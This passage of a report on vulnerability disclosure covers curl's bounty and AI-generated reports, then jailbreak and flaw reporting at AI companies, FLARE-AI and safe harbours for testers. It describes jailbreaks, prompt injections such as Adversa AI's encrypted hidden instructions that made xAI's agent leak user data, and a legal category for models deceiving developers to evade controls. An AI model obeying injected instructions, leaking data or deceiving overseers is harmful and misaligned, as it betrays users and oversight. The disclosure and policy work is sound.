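The drop in February could have been caused by the end of rewards or by the change of channel. People who wanted money had lost their reason to report, but others may not have found the new address yet. Stenberg suggested both explanations. The return to HackerOne helps a little to distinguish them, because reports came back in March even though there were still no rewards. This suggests that money wasn't necessary for a large volume of reports, at least once the tools had improved.

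HackerOne gave Stenberg figures for a group of other open-source programmes that also paid bounties. Over the four quarters before curl stopped paying, its report volume rose sharply, while volume at programmes such as Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. The existence of a bounty alone therefore does not explain curl's surge in 2025. Curl's fame or finders' expectation of easy money there may have contributed, but neither explanation has been tested.

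In spring 2026, Stenberg asked on social media whether others had also noticed more and better reports, and people from 27 other projects, including Ruby, said yes. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed the change were the most likely to answer. Still, most of these projects had not recently ended a bounty and changed platforms twice, as curl had, so better AI tools are the most likely common cause.

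The lack of rewards may still explain why the slop stayed away from curl, and Google's experience is consistent with that. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which had paid for flaws in projects such as Go, Angular and Protocol Buffers since 2022. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid". A programme that still paid was therefore receiving many invalid reports half a year after Stenberg said curl's slop problem was over. But Google's projects differ from curl in many other ways, and the company gave no counts. Google may also classify as invalid some reports that Stenberg would call ordinary bugs.

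Google left some routes open. It will still process reports from before October, accepts some flaws that affect its cloud products through another bounty, and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027. It also directs people to a separate programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code, including repairs, which are now scarcer than reports.

Public credit can attract low-quality reports even when no money is offered. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, wrote that all the security reports his project had recently received were obviously AI-generated. He suspects that some people care more about seeing their name on a CVE entry than about the fix. His project has become stricter about severity and sometimes declines to request a CVE entry for a minor flaw.

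The Internet Bug Bounty may have created a better test than curl's of how rewards affect reports. It paused payouts in spring 2026, apparently in part because of the surge in reports (*Daniel's week*, 11 April 2026). Projects that relied on the fund lost their rewards at the same time, and many presumably kept the same reporting channel. Researchers could compare how many reports these projects received each month, and what share were valid, with the figures for projects that kept paying rewards from other sources. Both groups had access to the same AI tools, so any difference that appeared after the pause would probably be due to the loss of rewards.

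### Filters and the honest newcomer

Ana, the student with the bus receipts, has one report to send, no reputation, and no plans to look for more flaws. An ideal filter would place no burden on her but would stop someone who sends out hundreds of unchecked AI findings.

*GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes the caps that GitHub introduced in October. They limit how many private reports one account can file each day, both to a single project and across the whole site. GitHub keeps the numbers secret. Someone who reports only occasionally would never reach such a cap, although a determined spammer can open more accounts.

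Project maintainers can also set their own daily limit on all new reports and exempt people they trust. This is riskier for newcomers, because maintainers don't know them yet and so won't have exempted them. If a project accepts five reports a day and automated accounts have sent five by noon, a newcomer has to try again the next day and may not bother.

Reputation thresholds directly exclude people without a track record. Stenberg would like a reporting system that can require a minimum account age, and he expects to need reputation scores from other projects in the long run. But he writes that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it anything before. A strict threshold would therefore remove most of the channel's users, along with much of the slop. Using reputation to order the queue would do less harm than making it an entry requirement, provided staff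 still read some reports from strangers every week.

**Deposits** work well on paper when a vendor pays rewards. Suppose Farebox pays $500 per valid report. A spammer whose reports have a 2% chance of being valid expects $10 from each. If Farebox demands a $20 deposit and keeps it when a report is invalid, the spammer expects to lose $9.60 per report:

0.02 × $500 − 0.98 × $20 = −$9.60

Ana, who has an 80% chance of being right, would still expect to gain $396. But if Farebox pays no rewards, she would expect to lose $4 by reporting. Deposits therefore make least sense for the unpaid channels that most vendors run. They also fail to deter people who believe a chatbot's false assurance that they have found something serious, at least until those people have lost a deposit or two.

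Stenberg rejected a related proposal to charge finders a small fee. He argued that international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He did not rule out that curl might need one later.

Writing a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, used to take a skilled finder up to several days. Stenberg now asks for one, ideally with a proposed fix and a short first paragraph that the finder wrote without AI. He says a reproducer takes "just a prompt or two" with current tools. That makes the requirement much easier for newcomers to meet, but also for people who submit reports in bulk.

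A vendor can run a reproducer on an isolated machine, which makes it an easy way to catch invented crashes. It is less useful against the reports that now take up most of curl's time. The 45 scanner findings came with reproducers, but 36 were real bugs that the team didn't consider vulnerabilities. A reproducer can show that curl misbehaves under an odd combination of settings, but a maintainer still has to judge whether anyone would use that combination. The human-written paragraph may be the better test, since Stenberg argues that people who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences don't yet understand it. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), many people who send reports now can't answer the maintainers' follow-up questions.

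**AI triage** requires nothing from newcomers in advance, but they have little protection if the model makes a mistake. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 reports, of which 40 are valid, and uses a model that passes 95% of the valid ones and rejects 90% of the rest. The staff then read 134 reports, 87% fewer than before, and 38 of them are valid, which raises the valid share from 4% to 28%. The model also rejects two valid reports, and nobody will notice them among the 866 rejections unless the vendor regularly checks a random sample or offers an appeal.

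Whether a model can reach such accuracy depends on the task. Models should be good at spotting duplicates, which have become more common because many finders run the same tools on the same code. They should also be able to run a reproducer and summarise a report of several hundred lines. But Stenberg finds that they still judge severity badly and can't reliably tell a bug from a vulnerability, so a vendor that used AI to make that distinction would be relying on it where it is weakest.

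**Checking before submission** moves the work from maintainers to whoever ran the scan. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which a Microsoft model scanned six open-source projects and produced thousands of raw findings. Staff reduced these to 99 private reports. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

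商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) reports that by 15 November the maintainers had repaired 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those repairs had reached an official release. At least 55 of the reports were therefore good enough to act on, though most users did not yet have the fixes. According to the article, manual checking took about two days per project. That is about one person-hour per report if one researcher did the checking, and nearly seven if all seven worked both days. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that understanding an ordinary security report takes 30 to 60 minutes before any repair begins.

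Vendors shouldn't demand this standard from everyone, since Ana can't hire seven researchers. They could reasonably demand it from companies that scan other people's code in bulk, which cause much of the load and have the staff to do the checking. Even after careful checking, people may still disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In June, a professional security engineer spent a week on curl's code and produced 22 issues. The team treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability at the time, according to *Daniel's week* (12 June 2026).

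### Whether outside reports still matter

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, doubts that maintainers still owe outside reports special attention. He starts from an implicit bargain in which finders offered an insight that the project could not easily get elsewhere and kept it secret until there was a fix. In return, maintainers answered quickly and gave credit, which they don't owe to someone who files an ordinary bug.

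He argues that AI has reduced the value of both things finders offered, expertise and secrecy. Language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them too. Secrecy matters less because attackers can run the same models without waiting for a public report. Projects lack the ability to tell which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. He therefore considers reading outside reports about as productive as reading a model's raw output. He would rather maintainers spent their time on triage, quick repairs and prevention, and ran AI analysis routinely during development.

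In the break-even rule, B has fallen sharply, because a report of a flaw that the project's own scan would have found is worth almost nothing. The curl figures support part of this. The scanner's 11% and the inbox's 15% are close, as Valsorda predicted, and Stenberg thinks other people would probably have reported the scanner's findings if he hadn't asked for the scan. Valsorda at first thought curl's July pause went too far, but by the time he published his essay, he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

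People with access to the same AI models don't all find the same flaws. The curl team already used AI to analyse its code, and a first scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had found one low-severity problem. Then, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though curl's team thought the necessary conditions were very hard to meet. It was the project's first high-severity vulnerability in about three years. The security company Aisle, whose staff combine AI tools with their own expertise, has found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*).

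Valsorda makes an exception for trusted partners, and he could answer that these qualify. But most people who write to curl are strangers, and trust has to start with a first report. Tong's report came more than a month before curl joined Anthropic's scanning service. If curl had ignored unsolicited reports in September, it might have missed the most important one of the year.

That report also shows why the calm of July is weak evidence for closing a channel. If a flaw this serious is reported about once every three years, a one-month pause has roughly a 3% chance of coinciding with the report. Thirty-five out of 36 vendors would conclude that they had lost nothing by pausing. High-severity flaws make up a tiny share of reports but perhaps most of the benefit, so neither the share of reports that are valid nor a quiet month is a good measure of what a vendor would lose by closing its channel.

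The argument about secrecy is also weaker than Valsorda suggests, because a public report can reveal a flaw that some attackers would not have found themselves. The curl team seems to handle this sensibly. It now discusses minor flaws openly, but it kept the details of Tong's finding private for 29 days until a fixed version was ready.

Valsorda writes about open-source projects, where anyone can scan the code. But Ana found her flaw on a running website, and the company behind it may never have scanned anything. Outsiders also find servers that their owners have forgotten, like the ones missing from the Commerce Department's list, and an owner can't scan a system it doesn't know it has. In these cases, an outside report may still be the only warning before an attack.

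## Where to report flaws in AI systems

The bus-receipt flaw Ana found worked every time she tried it and disappeared once the developers added a check. Suppose she now finds a page of text that gets the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to explain how to break into a company's network when she pastes it in front of a question they would normally refuse. A prompt like this, which defeats an AI model's safeguards, is called a jailbreak. All four companies have public reporting channels, but most of these are for ordinary vulnerabilities, and the companies mostly don't count a jailbreak as one.

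### Why a jailbreak is harder to report than a software bug

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that the CVE catalogue's definition of a vulnerability requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that gives Ana dangerous advice doesn't obviously fit, because it leaks nobody's data and keeps running normally. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use the broader term "flaw" for any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. They distinguish flaws from incidents, which are events that have already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Ana's jailbreak is a flaw, and if a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, the break-in is an incident.

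AI models can also respond differently to the same prompt. If Ana's prompt works on one company's model in 30% of attempts, an employee who tries it three times has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing only refusals, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. Ana should therefore state how many times she tried the prompt and how many times it worked, instead of sending one screenshot of a success.

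Some errors aren't worth reporting, because people expect AI models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The developer learns almost nothing from one unwanted email that gets through, but does learn something from an easy method for getting any email through. Other errors are so serious that even a single one is worth reporting.

A developer may have to retrain a model or add a filter to fix a jailbreak, because correcting a line of code usually isn't enough. Either change can affect how the model handles harmless requests. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 for about two weeks over a jailbreak. According to The Stack, Amazon had reported that it could bypass some of the model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes the fix as a new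 filter, which also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Sometimes a developer enforces its rules instead of changing the product. When the UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports in 2025, some led to engineering fixes and others to policy enforcement.

A fix may not last, because a flaw can return in a later version of the model. Users often can't see which version they are using, so when the model refuses, Ana may not know whether the company has fixed the problem or her attempt just happened to fail.

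There is no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily they could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could discover it. A jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve, even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4j flaw of December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score 0. To use the scale, triage staff have to know what other tools and models can do.

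The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A supplier can fix a faulty software component once for all the products that share it, but each AI developer has to deal with a jailbreak in its own model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to contact each one.

### One jailbreak and four companies

Ana might start with OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI's security.txt file directed finders to its security bounty on Bugcrowd. A year earlier, that bounty's rules had excluded reports about the model's behaviour and directed them to a feedback form. OpenAI (2026) announced a second bounty in March for safety problems that aren't ordinary vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, but the company sometimes runs private programmes on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can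 apply to join. It may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if it can take specific steps to fix them. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers also excludes jailbreaks. If none of the exceptions applies, Ana can use OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content.

Anthropic has more reporting routes, and it is harder to tell which one applies. Its security.txt file leads to a HackerOne form and a disclosure policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) directs jailbreak reports to the "usersafety" mailbox instead of that form. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules also exclude jailbreaks but list a different mailbox, "modelbugbounty".

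Some jailbreaks have their own reporting channels. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* is a form for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful questions, in this case about biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for the same kind of jailbreak, and finders have to apply to take part. In mid-2026 the company also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Ana's prompt is about breaking into networks, so this programme seems the best fit if the prompt works on Fable 5.

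Anthropic's biological bounty can conflict with the aim of warning everyone affected by a flaw. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's permission, even after a fix. Taken literally, this rule would stop a participant from telling Google that the same jailbreak works on its model. Yet Anthropic's disclosure policy asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each company.

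Google's bounty for its AI products accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company distinguishes, and Google directs reports about forbidden content to other channels (Longpre and colleagues). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreaks, that they affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be infeasible.

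Microsoft also has an AI bounty, with a separate severity table for AI flaws. Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the bounty excluded prompt injections (instructions an attacker inserts into the text a model reads) unless they gave access to other users' privileged information.

In practice, whether a bounty covers an attack depends largely on whether it harms another user. If Ana types the text into her own chat, no other user is directly affected. OpenAI's safety bounty would cover the attack if she could hide the text in a web page, where it took over visitors' AI agents and made them leak private emails. This distinction simplifies triage, because a leak of someone's data is easier to verify than dangerous advice. But it leaves out people who don't use the chatbot, such as someone whose network a criminal breaks into with the chatbot's help.

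OpenAI also requires such a hijack to work at least 50% of the time. The rule saves staff from investigating rare failures, but a short test can give the wrong result. An attack that works half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten tries. Attacks well below the threshold can also do a lot of damage. If a hidden instruction works once in ten attempts and 1,000 agents read it, the attacker can expect to hijack about 100 of them.

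A finder may also not know which part of the system is at fault, as with the report that xAI left unresolved for eleven weeks. *Policy Pulse* explains that Adversa AI hid instructions in encrypted text that the filters couldn't read, then got xAI's agent to decrypt and follow them. The attack sent the user's name, rough location, subscription level and prompts to a server that an attacker could control. The same technique also worked on a version of Google's Gemini, though much less often by August. Adversa AI argued that the fix belonged in the software around the model, not in the model. *Policy Pulse* warns that a company that sends every report labelled "AI" to its model-safety team would send this one to the wrong people. xAI's silence may have had another cause.

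One finder describes a similar experience with Anthropic. According to *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, the finder submitted a report in early 2026 and received two template messages from a staff member, but no substantive follow-up in 94 days and no reply from the "modelbugbounty" mailbox. This is only the finder's account, and the reported problem may not have been a real flaw.

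### What other AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide the underlying models, only 8% had no channel. The table shows how often the policies placed some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

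| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucinations") | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies are more willing to accept flaws that expose data or let someone copy a valuable model than flaws that only produce bad text. Their most common reasons for excluding flaws were that the behaviour was normal for a model or that the finder couldn't show enough harm.

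A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy and fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. But someone who finds a flaw can't know in advance whether such a policy will cover it.

Many companies also build on someone else's model. If the help chatbot on Farebox's website runs on OpenAI's model, Ana's prompt may work there too, but Farebox can't retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies forward such reports to the model's developer or say publicly whose model they use and where to report its flaws.

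Their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty, and cover what companies say they accept, not how many reports arrive.

### Proposals for a common process

Cattell and colleagues proposed that developers judge a report against what they have promised about the model. Under their system, coordinated flaw disclosure, each developer publishes a model card describing the model's purpose and the known problems the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. The developer of a malware detector could promise in the card that the detector misses at most 10% of malicious files and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of harmless ones. Someone who finds a flaw submits examples and argues that they show the promise is broken.

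The developer then checks whether the examples support the claim. It can reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the finder reported only the failures and left out thousands of correct results. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential data without showing it to the finder. If the developer or the panel accepts the report, the examples become an automatic test for later versions of the model.

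Under this system, Ana's prompt would reveal a flaw in a chatbot whose card promises that it won't help with hacking, but not in a bare model whose card states that it has no safeguards. A developer could exploit this by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address the problem by requiring the card to cover any purpose for which enough people use the model, even if the developer never intended it, but they don't say how many people are enough. The definition in *FLARE-AI* depends less on the developer's wording because it also counts violations of implied policies, although this gives the two sides more to argue about.

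In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell described the process as untested and said that parts of it were being tried out at the second Generative Red Team, a public AI-testing event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, focuses more on getting reports to everyone who needs them. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, summarise its main proposals as a standard report format, clear rules and legal protection for testers, and a central hub that collects flaws and shares them between organisations. Both work for HackerOne, which contributed to the paper and sells reporting programmes, so they have a stake in these proposals.

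*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a hub could use tags. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model, while a government agency could subscribe to all flaws that affect cybersecurity. Ana would only have to describe the flaw she found, and the hub would send her report to the right subscribers.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues put part of this proposal into practice with FLARE-AI, which they built with help from several of the organisations that would receive its reports. Before settling the design, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included AI developers, academics, security coordinators and people who run incident databases and bounty platforms.

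Many of the AI researchers interviewed for the paper didn't know that reporting channels existed, especially those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or couldn't tell which one suited a particular flaw. Even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the CVE catalogue. The paper gives no percentages. Ordinary users are probably even less likely to know about these channels, since they don't look for AI flaws as part of their work.

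The table shows eight of the 12 systems, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Google AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Anthropic disclosure form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
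| CISA incident form | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The 12 systems have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three accept anonymous reports. One of the 12 is a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Some governments use it internally, so the public can't submit anything through it.

To report a security flaw that affects OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and also ask CERT/CC for help, a finder would have to fill in at least 30 required fields on four forms (4 + 8 + 5 + 13), repeating much of the information. The forms can still leave out details that developers need. For example, to reproduce a flaw in Claude, Anthropic needs to know the version, the mode and whether the finder used its website or another company's product, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether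 the finder has published the flaw or is about to.

The experts disagreed about how long a reporting form should be. People who find flaws wanted a short form and warned that a long one would put people off, while those who receive reports wanted more detail so they could act quickly.

### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups with eight steps that change depending on the finder's answers. Step 1 has three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If it does, the form blocks the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when it is evidence. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this.

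The other two questions determine the type of report.

| | Someone could misuse the flaw | No misuse likely |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has already happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

Ana knows of no harm caused by her jailbreak prompt, but a criminal could use it, so she would file a vulnerability report. Most security policies define "vulnerability" more narrowly and would exclude her jailbreak.

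In step 2 Ana names the affected systems and can leave her contact details. The next steps cover the kind of harm, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, evidence and any plans to publish. The form hides fields that don't apply to her case. She can choose "unknown" for technical details she doesn't know, an option Longpre and colleagues added after testers complained. She rates the harm to individuals and to society separately, because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage to one person but a lot across millions of people.

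In step 8 Ana can download the report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and send it herself. She can also let FLARE-AI send it. Because she named four companies' models, the form suggests all four developers, along with suitable coordinators and databases. She chooses the recipients, and each receives a copy by email or through a direct connection to its system. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally. When the paper came out, several organisations had promised to connect their systems.

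Organisations don't have to accept a report just because it was sent to all of them. OpenAI could receive Ana's jailbreak within minutes and still reject it as out of scope. If Ana is wrong and uses a shared form to send her report to eight organisations, eight teams may have to check it. The security researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted worried about a flood of nearly identical reports and suggested using software to recognise them.

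Sharing a flaw report widely also makes it harder to keep the flaw secret until developers fix it. If each of ten recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to try early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found. This revealed confusing wording and missing options, but not whether the form would have persuaded anyone to report a flaw they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Longpre and colleagues did not measure FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates or triage, which they left to future research.

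Such research would have to count distinct flaws instead of reports, and get its figures from those who receive the reports. For a fair test, researchers could recruit people who have each found a flaw that affects several models, give a random half the form and the other half a list of contacts, and compare how many of the affected developers each flaw reaches within a month.

### Reports to governments

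Government routes for AI reports mostly cover incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a reporting route for both AI developers and the public, but only for "critical safety incidents" that involve the most advanced models. The law lists four kinds:

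- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

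Developers must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also report one.

Ana's jailbreak doesn't qualify, because it hasn't hurt anyone. The last category comes closest to covering flaws, since it requires no injury, but outsiders will rarely see a model deceive its own developer. CISA's form wouldn't suit her either, because it is for organisations reporting security incidents. CERT/CC is a better choice because it accepts reports about vulnerabilities in AI systems before anyone has exploited them, although it may not treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

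The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare official reports for regulators, though some of its recipients can forward information to them.

Counts of incidents and counts of flaws can give very different pictures of AI risk. Piao and colleagues looked at about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories and public submissions, so it probably overcounts visible harms and undercounts secret attacks.

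From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year. Most flaws could be counted only after someone had died or suffered serious harm, so a low number of incidents wouldn't mean that the models have few flaws.

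## Legal protection for AI testers and the reports received so far

To test whether her prompt works on four companies' chatbots, Ana has to type it into each one and then ask about breaking into networks. AI developers' terms of use generally forbid such requests, and a company that notices hers can close her account. A reporting channel is of little use to her if she loses her account before she finishes testing.

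### How testing a model breaks its terms of use

An AI developer's usage policy lists what people may not ask its models to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that anyone who breaks this policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close their account or take legal action. Testers have to break the policy on purpose, for example by asking a chatbot how to build a weapon to find out whether it will explain.

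Losing an account can end a research project, since people need one to use most of the leading models. The paper reports that public-interest testers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, and gave no warning or reason. Suspended users got no refund, which could cost them hundreds of dollars, and blocks on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The paper found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies it covered.

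Testers respond by choosing safer targets. Many test Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers, or OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. A flaw in Llama may not exist in another company's model, so the companies that testers avoid learn less about their own products. This evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who did test models. It leaves out people who were too worried to start, and the paper doesn't estimate how many fewer reports companies received as a result.

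An ordinary safe harbour covers security research, so it doesn't protect all AI testers. In early 2024 several AI developers promised not to sue people who looked for ways into other users' accounts, but most made no such promise to people who tested whether a chatbot was biased or would write hate speech. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research has a similar gap, because it defines that research in terms of security flaws. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

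The usual conditions of a safe harbour can also be poorly suited to AI testing. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, quoted by CyberScoop, researchers are expected to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. Ana could prove the bus company's flaw by opening one receipt, but she has to ask forbidden questions repeatedly to show that a jailbreak works about 30% of the time. Even 50 attempts would leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the company's monitoring software could flag all 50 as misuse.

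### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that AI developers make a legal promise and a technical one. The legal promise would work like Farebox's safe-harbour clause, but would cover everything the usage policy forbids, including biased and harmful text. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. The company also couldn't be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves at the time.

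The technical promise would protect researchers' accounts. In one version, researchers register their name, institution, account key, topics and dates before they start. If the company's software later flags an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they check whether they recognise the institution, whether the prompts match the registered plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A registered researcher whose account is still suspended can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days. In another version, universities and nonprofits approve researchers themselves and take responsibility for any misuse.

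Both versions suit academics with a research plan. They would do little for a hobbyist with no institution, or for Ana if she found her jailbreak by accident. The technical promise might therefore bring in more reports from universities but few more from the general public.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also argues for one.

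The main difficulty for developers is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for forbidden requests, and 100 of them belong to real researchers. If 1% of the other 9,900 users also claim to be doing research, and the company believes everyone who says so, then 99 of the 199 accounts it spares belong to impostors. The impostors would still face the model's normal refusals, but they could keep trying until something worked.

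The paper gives the usual reply that people who break the rules lose their protection. This works better for the legal promise than for the technical one, because a company can sue an impostor afterwards but can't take back weapon instructions its model has already given. Registration should reduce the risk, since few criminals would want to give a name and university that the company can check. Companies may also worry about their trade secrets. The paper acknowledges that the trade-off between more testing and more misuse needs empirical study.

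### What companies and governments have adopted

In January 2024, before the paper came out, OpenAI saw a draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though it remained unclear exactly which activities this covered. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

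In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard clause for AI research that its customers can add to their programmes. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne says the clause covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs. It also says that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and that protection shouldn't depend on researchers accepting terms when they submit a report. This last condition would help people who test first and read the policy later.

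The clause covers most of the legal promise proposed in 2024, but HackerOne doesn't mention a commitment to keep researchers' accounts open. The clause applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Farebox's help chatbot runs on OpenAI's model, Farebox can authorise tests of its chatbot but can't stop OpenAI from acting against the tester. Adopting the clause doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue people over jailbreaks and still refuse jailbreak reports.

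New HackerOne programmes get the ordinary safe harbour by default but have to opt in to the one for AI research. HackerOne recommends the AI safe harbour and shows a badge on the pages of companies that adopt it, but gives no adoption figures. It presumably knows when each programme opted in, so it could check whether reports increased afterwards.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the full proposal. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not disrupting the service. But evaluators have to apply, and the company selects them, so the promise doesn't cover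 someone who finds a flaw as an ordinary user.

In the United States, a 2023 petition asked for research into bias in generative AI to be exempt from section 1201, the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. This supports the case for the technical promise, since a copyright exemption can't reopen a suspended account. Renewing the existing exemption for security research wouldn't extend it to bias research.

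### Research that uses AI to test something else

A safe harbour for AI testing would protect Ana when she looks for flaws in a chatbot. She faces a different problem when she asks a chatbot to help her scan Farebox's website, because it may refuse a request that looks like preparation for an attack, even though Farebox's policy allows the scan.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an August review by disclose.io, examined whether new laws could make such refusals more common. It covered ten bills in seven US states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large AI developers, and none of them creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses AI.

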